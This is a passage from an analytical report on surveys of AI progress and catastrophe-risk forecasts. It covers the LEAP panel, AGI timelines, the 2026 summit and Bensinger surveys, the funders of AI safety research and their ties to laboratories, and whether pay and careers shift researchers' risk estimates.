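Murphy and colleagues found 68 forecasts for which they could say which answer meant more AI progress, and compared all six pairs of the four expert groups on each one. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8 percent, were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. If the groups had identical views, about 20 would be significant by chance.

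The researchers concluded that the professions' forecasts do not discernibly differ, which may be slightly too strong. Somewhat more results were significant than chance would produce, but because the forecasts are related, a few real or accidental differences could show up many times. With about 70 people in most groups, the tests could also easily miss moderate differences. They would almost certainly have detected large and consistent ones, such as economists expecting half as much progress as industry staff on most questions.

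LEAP members, a largely separate group of people, also answered a shorter version of the economic survey in February 2026. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 15 percent for the median computer scientist and 23 percent for industry and policy staff. If rapid progress happened, economists forecast growth of 4.0 percent for 2050, while computer scientists forecast 5.5 percent and industry and policy staff 6.0 percent. Computer scientists therefore thought rapid progress less likely than economists did but expected it to have a larger effect, which is perhaps the clearest sign that the professions differ over economics rather than technology.

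Superforecasters differed from the experts somewhat more often than the experts differed among themselves. The two groups' answers were statistically indistinguishable on 69 percent of forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress than the experts on 26 percent and more on 4 percent. The typical difference was small. In a random pairing of an expert and a superforecaster, the expert would predict faster progress about 55 percent of the time, ignoring ties.

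A few differences were much larger. The median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20 percent of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8 percent. But superforecasters expected drugs discovered with AI to account for 45 percent of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25 percent.

In the first LEAP survey, respondents estimated what share of panel members would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, which the original report wrongly presented as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. Someone who was sure that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" and most of the rest "moderate" would see almost no chance that the panel's verdict would be rapid progress. After readers pointed out the problem in comments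 on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised both the report and the post.

### When the panel expects AGI

LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about AGI. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

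These years assume that AGI arrives, so they make it sound more certain than the panel thinks it is. The panel gives AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, and an even chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives at all, which works out to roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050. Without that assumption, the date by which the experts would give AGI an even chance must therefore be later than 2050.

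Superforecasters gave the earlier date, although in LEAP's first three surveys they had usually expected less progress than experts on the minority of forecasts where the two groups disagreed. The three-year difference is too small to support much of a conclusion, since the experts' lower and upper quartiles were 26 years apart (2039 and 2065). Both groups had also raised their expectations of AI's overall impact since the summer of 2025, so a difference between one group's older forecast and the other's newer one could be due to when the forecasts were made.

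### What growth forecasts leave out

These growth forecasts don't show how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. An economist who expects 3.5 percent growth under rapid progress could give the same three percentiles whether they thought human extinction was almost impossible or 9 percent likely, because the 10th percentile doesn't show how bad the worst tenth of outcomes would be. Some respondents may also have ignored extinction, since nobody would be left to measure GDP.

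Higher growth forecasts do not imply lower estimates of catastrophic risk either, because AI powerful enough to double the economy every few years might also be harder to control. One economist in the study wrote that rapid progress might outpace people's ability to control AI, destroy most of civilisation and reduce growth to zero. Several others mentioned existential risk or social unrest, but they were not asked how likely they thought these were.

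No published survey seems to have asked a sizeable group of economists for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The 2022 tournament had no separate group of economists. Claims that economists worry less about extinction than AI researchers do are therefore based on individual statements or on forecasts about something else.

In an older survey on climate change, *Expert Opinion on Climatic Change* (1994), William Nordhaus asked 19 experts, including economists, other social scientists and natural scientists, how much given amounts of warming would harm the world economy. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as those of mainstream economists. As in the study of AI, respondents had to assume the same physical change, so they disagreed about its consequences.

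The gap over AI is far smaller. Economists expected growth in 2050 to be 1.5 percentage points higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress, while AI experts expected a difference of 2.7 points, less than twice as much. In both surveys, though, the economists predicted the smaller effect, perhaps because their discipline pays close attention to how people and businesses adapt.

Nordhaus's survey was tiny, so a few natural scientists with strong views could account for much of the difference. The wording and presentation of the questions may matter too. Karger and colleagues showed everyone the historical growth figures and suspect that this pulled forecasts towards past trends, which would also have brought the groups closer together. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, so economists and AI professionals would have to rely more on their own ideas of how well societies cope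 with new dangers. Their catastrophe estimates could therefore differ much more than their growth forecasts.

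## Safety researchers and the philanthropy that pays them

Safety researchers give much higher probabilities of AI catastrophe than machine-learning researchers in general, but they disagree among themselves about as much as the wider field does. Philanthropy pays for much of their work outside the laboratories, and over half of that money comes from Coefficient Giving. Several of the largest funders, or their main backers, have or once had money in a frontier laboratory, so philanthropic and commercial funding are harder to separate than they look.

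### The 2026 summit survey

The Summit on Existential Security is an invitation-only meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). In February 2026, people due to attend answered questions about risk, timelines and priorities. The organisers described them as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, and published answers from the 59 who agreed to share theirs.

The risk question, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?", did not mention AI. One respondent explained that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Most people at such a meeting presumably had AI in mind, but strictly speaking their answers are upper limits on their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

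Respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of AGI. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing the work better and more cheaply than humans.

| Question | Median | Mean | Middle half | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year with an even chance of AGI | 2033 | 2034 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |

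The most common risk estimates were between 20 and 29 percent, but nine of the 59 people gave 70 percent or more. The standard deviation was 24 percentage points, almost the same as the 23 points among machine-learning researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. In a sample with equal numbers from both surveys, group membership would account for about 13 percent of the variance. This figure is rough because the questions differed, but it is many times the share that whether someone works in industry or academia could plausibly explain.

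Respondents agreed far more about timelines. The middle half of their AGI dates spanned five years, compared with 26 years for the experts on the LEAP panel, who used a different definition. People with shorter timelines tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines account for about 6 percent of the variance in risk estimates.

Some of the remaining spread comes from respondents interpreting "disempowerment" differently, so two people who expected the same future could have given very different answers. One respondent put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

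### Who gets invited

According to CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, a committee of eight advisers chose some of the guests for an earlier meeting of about 160 people, based on their work and likely usefulness to other attendees. The organisers also asked about 25 people to recommend contacts who were less well known in the community. CEA does not seem to have published a similar account for 2026.

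Critics of the 2026 results argued that such invitations favour people who are worried about AI. One critic thought the guests represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. He or she objected to a process in which organisers invite like-minded people, give them memos to read and then report that leaders in the field agree. Another said that people who expect AGI to be far away have less reason to become safety leaders, which would also bias the timeline estimates. An attendee thought only two or three of the field's five main camps were decently represented.

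The organisers accepted that the guests were selected for their views, which they considered fair for an event about existential risk. They doubted that the memos had much influence, because many people had probably answered before reading them. The published results also include a warning that the sample was self-selected. The organisers' defence of the meeting seems reasonable, but because of how the sample was selected, the median of 25 percent describes a particular professional network and should not be used as an estimate for AI experts in general.

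### Bensinger's 2021 survey

An older survey is more useful for comparing organisations. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people, of whom 44 replied. The recipients worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford or the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, or had recently left OpenAI.

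Both questions concerned the chance that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The median answer was 20 percent and the mean about 30 when the cause was too little technical safety research. The median was 30 percent and the mean about 40 when the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. These figures may overstate respondents' estimates of an outright disaster, because the wording could include a pleasant future that falls far short of what was possible. One respondent said they would have given a lower number for destruction alone.

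The table shows the answers on AI systems not doing what people intended.

| Stated employer | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% |
| All other named employers | 22 | 26% | 28% |
| OpenAI | Part of the 22 | 26% | 21% |
| DeepMind | 0 | None | None |
| No employer stated | 17 | 35% | 45% |

The 22 people in the second row came from four organisations, including Open Philanthropy, with an average of five or six people from each. In a group of five, one person answering 80 instead of 20 percent would raise the mean by 12 points, so the OpenAI figure is very uncertain. The 17 people who gave no employer could also have changed several rows if they had named one. MIRI's answers still stand out. Without its five respondents, the survey's mean would fall from 40 to about 35 percent.

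Philanthropic funding cannot explain why MIRI's staff were so pessimistic. FHI also relied on philanthropy, yet at least four of its staff gave about 10 percent on both questions. The gap between MIRI and FHI was much larger than the gap between OpenAI, a company, and the other organisations apart from MIRI.

Bensinger had predicted that over 80 percent of safety researchers at five of these organisations would give more than a 10 percent chance of a drastically worse future through unsolved safety problems. On the closest question in his survey, 11 of 19 (58 percent) did. Outsiders probably overestimate the field's pessimism too, if someone inside it could do so by that much.

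Another 2021 survey, of 75 safety and governance researchers, found a median estimate of only 10 percent for an existential catastrophe due to AI, and a mean of 23 percent. Its definition included misuse, which should have raised the answers. But only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, and respondents had to choose from a list with 14 options below 10 percent and two above 90, which may have made low answers seem more normal. The median for "safety researchers" in 2021 could therefore be 10 or 30 percent, depending on who received the survey and how it presented the question.

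Later polls of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, do not settle the matter. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed about 125 of them for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024), and roughly 80 percent were receiving funding for that work. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh announced a panel of 14 "alignment researchers" in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (July 2026). The panel is too small to represent the field, and it uses the term fairly broadly, since it includes the blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo.

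### Who pays for the work

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the most complete list of funders. Manifund, a grantmaking platform that appears on its own list, warns that many figures are best guesses and that the list may count money twice when one funder passes it to another. The shares below are calculated from the bulletin's expected totals for 2026, which add up to about $1.85 billion.

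| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2% |
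| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15M | $40M | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 1% |
| Four smaller funders | About $7M | $33M | 2% |

Coefficient Giving's share was about 72 percent in 2025, so the field is becoming somewhat less dependent on it. Much of that change comes from counting the OpenAI Foundation, which said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants related to AI resilience but had not published a list of them by 1 November. Without the foundation, Coefficient's 2026 share would be 62 percent.

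The funders on the list are also less independent of one another than they appear. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz also funded $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and he backs Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded the rest of the SFF round and also backs Lightcone Commons.

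Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who has compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three.

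A few people make these funding decisions. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It took Coefficient 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. It finds most of its grants through its own research rather than through applications. Project Tailwind, its programme for founders of new organisations, accepts applications but automatically removes those unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI.

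Other funders have different priorities. SFF relies on part-time recommenders. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits, off-switches and liability laws for AI. Macroscopic concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Astralis supports work in Asia and Europe. The OpenAI Foundation has no application process for AI safety funding.

### Funders with money in the laboratories

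The OpenAI Foundation has the clearest tie to a laboratory, because it owns a large stake in OpenAI. Other ties go back to Anthropic's first funding round in May 2021. Anthropic announced that Tallinn had led the round and that the other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, and the center is now called Macroscopic.

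Coefficient Giving, SFF, Schmidt Sciences and Macroscopic account for about 64 percent of the field's philanthropic funding expected in 2026, or 77 percent with the OpenAI Foundation included. All of these funders or their main backers have held shares in a frontier laboratory. The 2021 announcement does not show who still owns shares, and investors may not let their holdings guide their grants, but it would be wrong to assume that AI safety grants come from people with no stake in the industry.

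Coefficient has tried to limit the problem. Under a policy announced in October 2026, it and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, by default donate their shares in for-profit AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. This is meant to keep their AI policy funding independent of any financial interest in companies that AI policy would affect. The arrangement does not cover shares their donors own personally.

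Laboratory employees may soon become major funders. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the pledge by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80 percent of their wealth was worth $37.8 billion at a company valuation of $380 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic was aiming for a stock market listing at $2 trillion. If the founders' stakes were unchanged, the pledge would be worth about $200 billion at that valuation, and 1 percent of it would exceed all AI safety philanthropy expected in 2026. The founders may give much of the money to other causes, and the valuation could fall before they give anything.

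The people involved overlap too. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He has noted that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, found that these nonprofits have very different rules:

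| Organisation | Position on laboratory money |
|---|---|
| METR, which evaluates AI models | Refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Epoch AI | Accepts money from large laboratories |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI | No published conflict-of-interest policy on donations from laboratory employees |

Some recipients take both philanthropic and company-backed money. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, had more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, SFF and Schmidt Sciences among its principal supporters, along with the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier laboratories. Among the larger funders, Astralis goes furthest to avoid industry money, refusing it from major AI companies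 and their employees. A survey that classified FAR.AI's researchers as "nonprofit" would be correct but would not show whether company money supports their work.

### Does philanthropy pay for alarm?

The best-known version of this criticism came from Politico, where Brendan Bordelon reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, ran the fellowship. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention away from present harms and towards speculative long-term dangers, which might benefit the leading AI companies by delaying more immediate restrictions on them.

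Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. A funder that does not choose or supervise fellows has less control over what they say. But the reply does not fully answer the criticism, because the funder still chose to help this fellowship, rather than one on algorithmic bias or labour law, place people in government. The reporting is strong evidence that philanthropic money bought access to government for people interested in AI risk. It does not show that the money made them more worried, or that they gave advice they did not believe.

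Critics have made a similar complaint about research. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers thought the AI Impacts survey leaned towards alarm, and notes that Open Philanthropy had partly funded the organisation behind it. The funder's interest probably influenced the decision to ask about extinction. It is less likely to have produced the answers, since AI Impacts contacted authors from major conferences regardless of who paid them, and most respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

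Open Philanthropy has also funded research that weakens the case for alarm. It commissioned the Good Judgment review in which superforecasters put the risk described in Carlsmith's report at 1 percent, well below his own estimate. It also allowed one of its staff to publicise the result. Both decisions suggest that it was not looking only for frightening numbers.

On average, people at the 2026 summit leaned slightly towards spending less of the community's resources on misaligned AI taking over, while 43 of 59 wanted more spent on the danger of people using AI to seize power. Only 15 percent chose technical safety research as one of up to three areas that most needed significantly more money. These answers also do not fit the simple claim that people raise alarm because they are paid to, since someone defending their own grant would be unlikely to answer this way. However, many attendees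 probably work in policy and might gain from a shift towards it. The question was ambiguous, since some people may have assumed a fixed budget and others a growing one.

Others accuse the same funders of giving too little support to people who raise the alarm. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt frontier development, has said that Coefficient does not fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". SFF supports efforts to restrict AI but does not want to fund work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about it. The funders thus seem to favour people who take catastrophe seriously but also value technical research and cooperation with companies. This would put pressure on people who dismiss the risk and on those who want to stop development altogether.

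That pressure depends on how easily researchers can find money elsewhere. The broad view in memos written for the 2026 summit was that the field lacks talent more than funding, and Coefficient says its own staff time is the main limit on its work. Well-regarded researchers may therefore be able to disagree with a funder without much risk. A new organisation has less freedom if one funder controls over half of the money. Coefficient has acknowledged its large share of funding and asked other donors to correct its "blind spots". The funding totals and the complaints can't show whether such dependence changes what researchers believe.

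### Prizes for changing the funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, which financed projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects as part of the FTX Foundation, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for essays that substantially changed its views on AI. The views it published in advance included a 15 percent chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential through loss of control of AGI, assuming AGI arrived by 2070. Essays could win by moving the estimate in either direction. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November, before the contest had closed, so it is unknown whether the fund would have awarded a large prize to an essay arguing that its main concern was mistaken.

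Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 with two similar questions and divided $225,000 among six essays. Most of them argued that AI was less dangerous, or AGI further away, than worried people thought. One of the two $50,000 top prizes went to an essay arguing that low real interest rates showed that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution was not evidence that AI would suddenly escape its makers' control. Another winner estimated a less than 1 percent chance that AI would learn by default to deceive its developers about its goals.

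These awards count against the claim that Open Philanthropy rewarded only alarm about AI. But the judges were looking for essays that informed their thinking, and an essay can do that without changing anyone's conclusion. To show that the arguments had an effect, Open Philanthropy would have needed to publish its judges' estimates from before and after reading them, along with any grants it made or cancelled as a result.

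The prize pool was also tiny compared with the funder's other spending. It was slightly less than Open Philanthropy paid for the superforecasters' review, and about 0.06 percent of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. A contest attracts people who already have an argument and can write it up in their spare time. It offers much less to a researcher who wants to spend five years testing whether the risk is overstated, because that work requires a salary, colleagues and a funder willing to renew the grant if the risk does turn out to be overstated.

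## Pay, careers and research funding as an explanation

Pay, careers and research funding clearly affect who speaks publicly about AI risk and what they say about their employers. These incentives probably have a much smaller effect on anonymous estimates of the chance of catastrophe. If the best experimental evidence applies to AI, they might account for a fifth to a third of the gap between safety researchers' estimates and those of machine-learning researchers in general.

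### Changed beliefs and changed statements

Pay could change what people believe or only what they say, and anonymous surveys help to separate the two. An engineer has almost no financial reason to misreport their views in such a survey, because one anonymous answer among thousands cannot affect the company's valuation or the engineer's chances of promotion. If pay affects these answers, it must do so mainly by changing beliefs. In an interview or an open letter, pay could change people's beliefs or only what they say.

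Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. If he is right, their public statements understate their worry. Outsiders cannot check his evidence, because it comes from private conversations.

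### Which way the incentives point

Laboratory employees often own shares in their company, and talk of catastrophe could raise or lower the value of those shares. Playing down the risk may help a company avoid regulation, but warnings may also make its product seem extraordinarily powerful. Coxon evidently expected people to suspect this motive, since he insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". According to the L.A. Times, cynics also suspect that the biggest companies stress the dangers to attract rules that would keep new competitors out.

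Public alarm about AI could raise or lower an employee's wealth, depending on how much it increases the chance of regulation. Suppose an employee owns shares worth $1 million. Alarm makes the technology look more powerful and raises the shares' value by 5 percent, but it also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of regulation that would halve that value. The expected value is then $997,500, almost unchanged. If the added chance is 5 points, the expected gain is about $24,000, and if it is 20 points, the expected loss is $55,000. Few engineers could estimate these numbers well enough to know whether alarm would make them richer.

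Career incentives are easier to interpret, but they differ between companies. Sounding worried is unlikely to harm anyone's prospects at a company like Anthropic, where the chief executive talks openly about catastrophe, but it might where leaders dismiss such talk. This would make employees' views resemble those of their own leaders, and it gives no reason to expect laboratory staff as a whole to be complacent.

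Anthropic seems to regard financial motives as a problem when it hires. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes anonymous posts by job candidates who say interviewers asked how they would feel if the company's stock went to zero. One candidate told the interviewer they would be unhappy and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Two former employees said the question had not always been part of the process. The question is a weak filter, because candidates who mainly want the money have an incentive to say they wouldn't mind.

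Academics with company funding have a reason to keep the company's goodwill, since they may need another grant, more computing power or internships for their students. Their incentive is as ambiguous as the company's when the subject is catastrophic risk. The company's interest is much clearer on copyright, privacy or market power, so any effect of the funding should be easier to find in work on those topics.

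Safety researchers on philanthropic grants mostly have an incentive to rate the risk as high. A funder that wants to prevent catastrophes has little reason to pay for work on a negligible risk, and a single funder provides over half of the field's philanthropic money. But a funder also has little reason to pay for research by someone who considers catastrophe practically certain whatever anyone does. The safest position for a grant applicant is probably that the danger is serious and that good work could reduce it.

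### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

If pay had been holding back someone's views, those views should change after they leave the job. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, resigned from Google in spring 2023 at age 75. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that he had once thought AI might need up to 50 years to outsmart humans, but by then he tentatively expected it within 5 to 20.

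Hinton's AI timeline shortened while Google was still paying him. His later resignation changed what he felt free to say. Reuters' *Google AI pioneer says he quit to speak freely about technology's 'dangers'* (2023) quotes his explanation that he left so he could discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google".

Hinton's restraint seems to have been largely self-imposed. On principle, he never aired corporate grievances in public, according to The Irish Times' *Why 'godfather' of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023), and he had taken at least one concern privately to Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. Although he was worried about AI, he also did not sign the open letters of early 2023 that called for a six-month pause, because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies before resigning, as PC Gamer's *Godfather of deep learning quits Google and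 warns of AI dangers* reports.

Once he was free to speak, he said that Google had acted very responsibly, which counts against the idea that he had been hiding a low opinion of the company. His job may still have delayed his change of mind about AI, since nobody knows what he would have concluded, or when, without the job.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and the price of silence

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. Willison reproduces an account of OpenAI's exit agreement by the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the document. The agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned),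 which Piper thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

Kokotajlo refused, even though he expected to lose equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He remained bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

After Vox published its reporting, OpenAI said it would release former employees from most of these obligations and would not take vested equity from people who declined to sign. Before that, it had pressed at least one former employee hard to sign. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reports that when he sought legal advice instead, the company stopped saying it could cancel his equity and said it could prevent him from selling it.

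Kokotajlo stopped trusting OpenAI despite having a very large financial reason to keep trusting it. He then refused to sign the contract, which left him free to say so. The contract is the clearest evidence that money affects what people in AI say, because it offered them a large sum to stay silent, whatever they privately thought. Nobody knows how many signed and kept quiet. William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling superhuman AI, resigned that February and answered "no comment" when asked why.

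The agreement probably had a smaller effect on risk estimates. It banned criticism of OpenAI, and a former employee could presumably have answered in an anonymous survey that AI had a 30 percent chance of causing extinction without criticising the company.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon's case is less clear-cut. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts his time at Anthropic at three years, but that includes his earlier job at OpenAI. He told Mills (2026), in the Axios interview *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his first shares would have vested. He argued that he no longer had anything to gain by inflating Anthropic's valuation.

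That is true of Anthropic, but Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, so he could profit if his warning made frontier AI look more valuable. But he also suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, which would probably cost OpenAI's shareholders a lot of money. On balance, his message seems to have gone against his remaining financial interest.

He has no published estimate of the risk from before his resignation, so it is hard to say how far his view had changed. Gonzales (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits* that he still considered Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and did not think it was currently cutting corners, but he worried that competition would force it to do so later. He may have held much the same view when he joined and then found that he could not live with it.

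Coxon did not need to resign to say that AI could kill everyone. Researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him within days and kept their jobs, at least at first. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that one of them, Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate". Coxon at first decided only to leave, because he felt he could no longer be part of the work, according to *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* (International Business Times).

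Leaving also gave him new incentives. He told WIRED that he might go into independent commentary or work for an auditing or transparency agency. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* remarks that he will have more choices now than he had a week earlier. A reputation for taking AI risk seriously is an asset in those jobs, so former employees have career interests in their views too.

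### Why leavers are a poor sample

All three men were worried about AI when they left, but this is weak evidence of what the colleagues who stayed believed. People who think their employer is endangering the world have an extra reason to resign. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on long-term risks left over several months of 2024. If the most worried went first, the average estimate of AI risk among those remaining would have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

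Money also affects who can leave. Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety had usually worked for years first, presumably long enough for their stock to vest. An equally worried colleague with a mortgage and unvested shares might have stayed.

Some departures also get far more publicity than others. Coxon's announcement drew more than 100 million views. Jan Leike's similar warning, posted when he left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing, since the public had turned against data centres in the meantime. Someone who judges laboratory opinion from famous resignations is therefore relying on a few people who were worried enough to leave, could afford to, and happened to speak when the public was receptive.

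### What happens when chance assigns the side

Departures cannot show what the same person would have believed under different incentives, but random assignment comes closer. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) reports experiments at four international debating competitions, which already randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and argued over 19 motions on subjects such as climate policy and the regulation of technology companies.

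Debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and then, in a survey just before speaking, estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. One motion, for example, was to regret the EU's introduction of free movement. A statement for that motion was that over 35 percent of UK respondents to a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without border checks. If true, this would help the side supporting the motion.

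Debaters also estimated the chance that their side of the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. This measured their confidence in the case rather than in their own ability. Finally, they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

The researchers paid for accuracy on the first two questions. A debater's chance of winning a cash prize was

1 − (R − r/100)²

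where r is the stated probability in percent, and R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who believes a statement is 60 percent likely and says so has a 76 percent chance of winning. If they exaggerate and say 80, their chance falls to 72 percent. The rule therefore rewards people for reporting what they really believe.

| Measure | Gap between the sides before the debate | In standard deviations | Gap after the debate |
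|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts | 7.2 points | 0.26 | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the side's case | 5.9 points | 0.23 | 7.9 points |
| Donation, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps (not significant) | 0.05 | 0.20 steps |

On average, the two sides held the same factual beliefs at the start of the tournament, so the assignment caused the gap. The rise in confidence after the debate is smaller than it looks, because the later figure comes only from the two online tournaments, where the earlier gap was already 6.9 points.

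Debaters still favored their own side after an hour of hearing the other, even though they could list more opposing arguments than before. In the online tournaments, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80 percent of its post-debate size the next day. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias on facts, but just as much in their confidence. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the bias to preparation, in which people think up more arguments for their own side and then fail to allow for having searched harder for them.

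This is good evidence that an incentive to persuade can change sincere beliefs within minutes. A laboratory employee who spends years defending the company's plan, or a campaigner who spends years criticizing it, could sincerely come to believe their own arguments in a similar way.

### From debaters to AI researchers

An estimate of 5 percent cannot fall by seven points, so the effect must be converted to another scale, such as odds, before it can be compared with differences over AI. In the online tournaments, the two sides' average beliefs were 51.5 and 60.5 percent, and the odds at the second figure are about 1.44 times the odds at the first. Multiplying the odds of a 5 percent estimate by the same ratio raises it to about 7 percent.

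The median machine-learning researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave 5 percent, while the median guest at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security gave 25 percent to a somewhat broader question. Converted to odds, these answers differ by a factor of 6.3. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling is an equal step, the debating effect is about a fifth of that gap. It is about a third of the gap between the means, which were about 18 points apart. That gap is roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, and the debating effect is 0.26 standard deviations.

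These fractions are rough, and the true figure could be higher. Debaters had 15 minutes with an arbitrary position and little to lose, whereas a career reinforces the same position every working day. Laboratory experiments have found much larger effects, averaging 0.87 standard deviations in the studies Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed, which would be enough to cover the whole gap. In one of them, by Chen and Gesche, advisers who earned a commission for recommending an investment became 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. A paid employee's situation is closer to theirs than to a student debater's. But the study had only 99 participants, and Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that laboratory studies with large effects are more likely to be published.

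The true figure could also be lower. Most engineers never have to argue in public that AI is safe, and many people in AI had thought about the risk long before anyone paid them to. The debating gap is also between people with directly opposed tasks. A safety researcher has a reason to argue that the risk is high, but a typical machine-learning researcher has no comparable reason to argue that it is low.

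### Toxicologists and nuclear scientists

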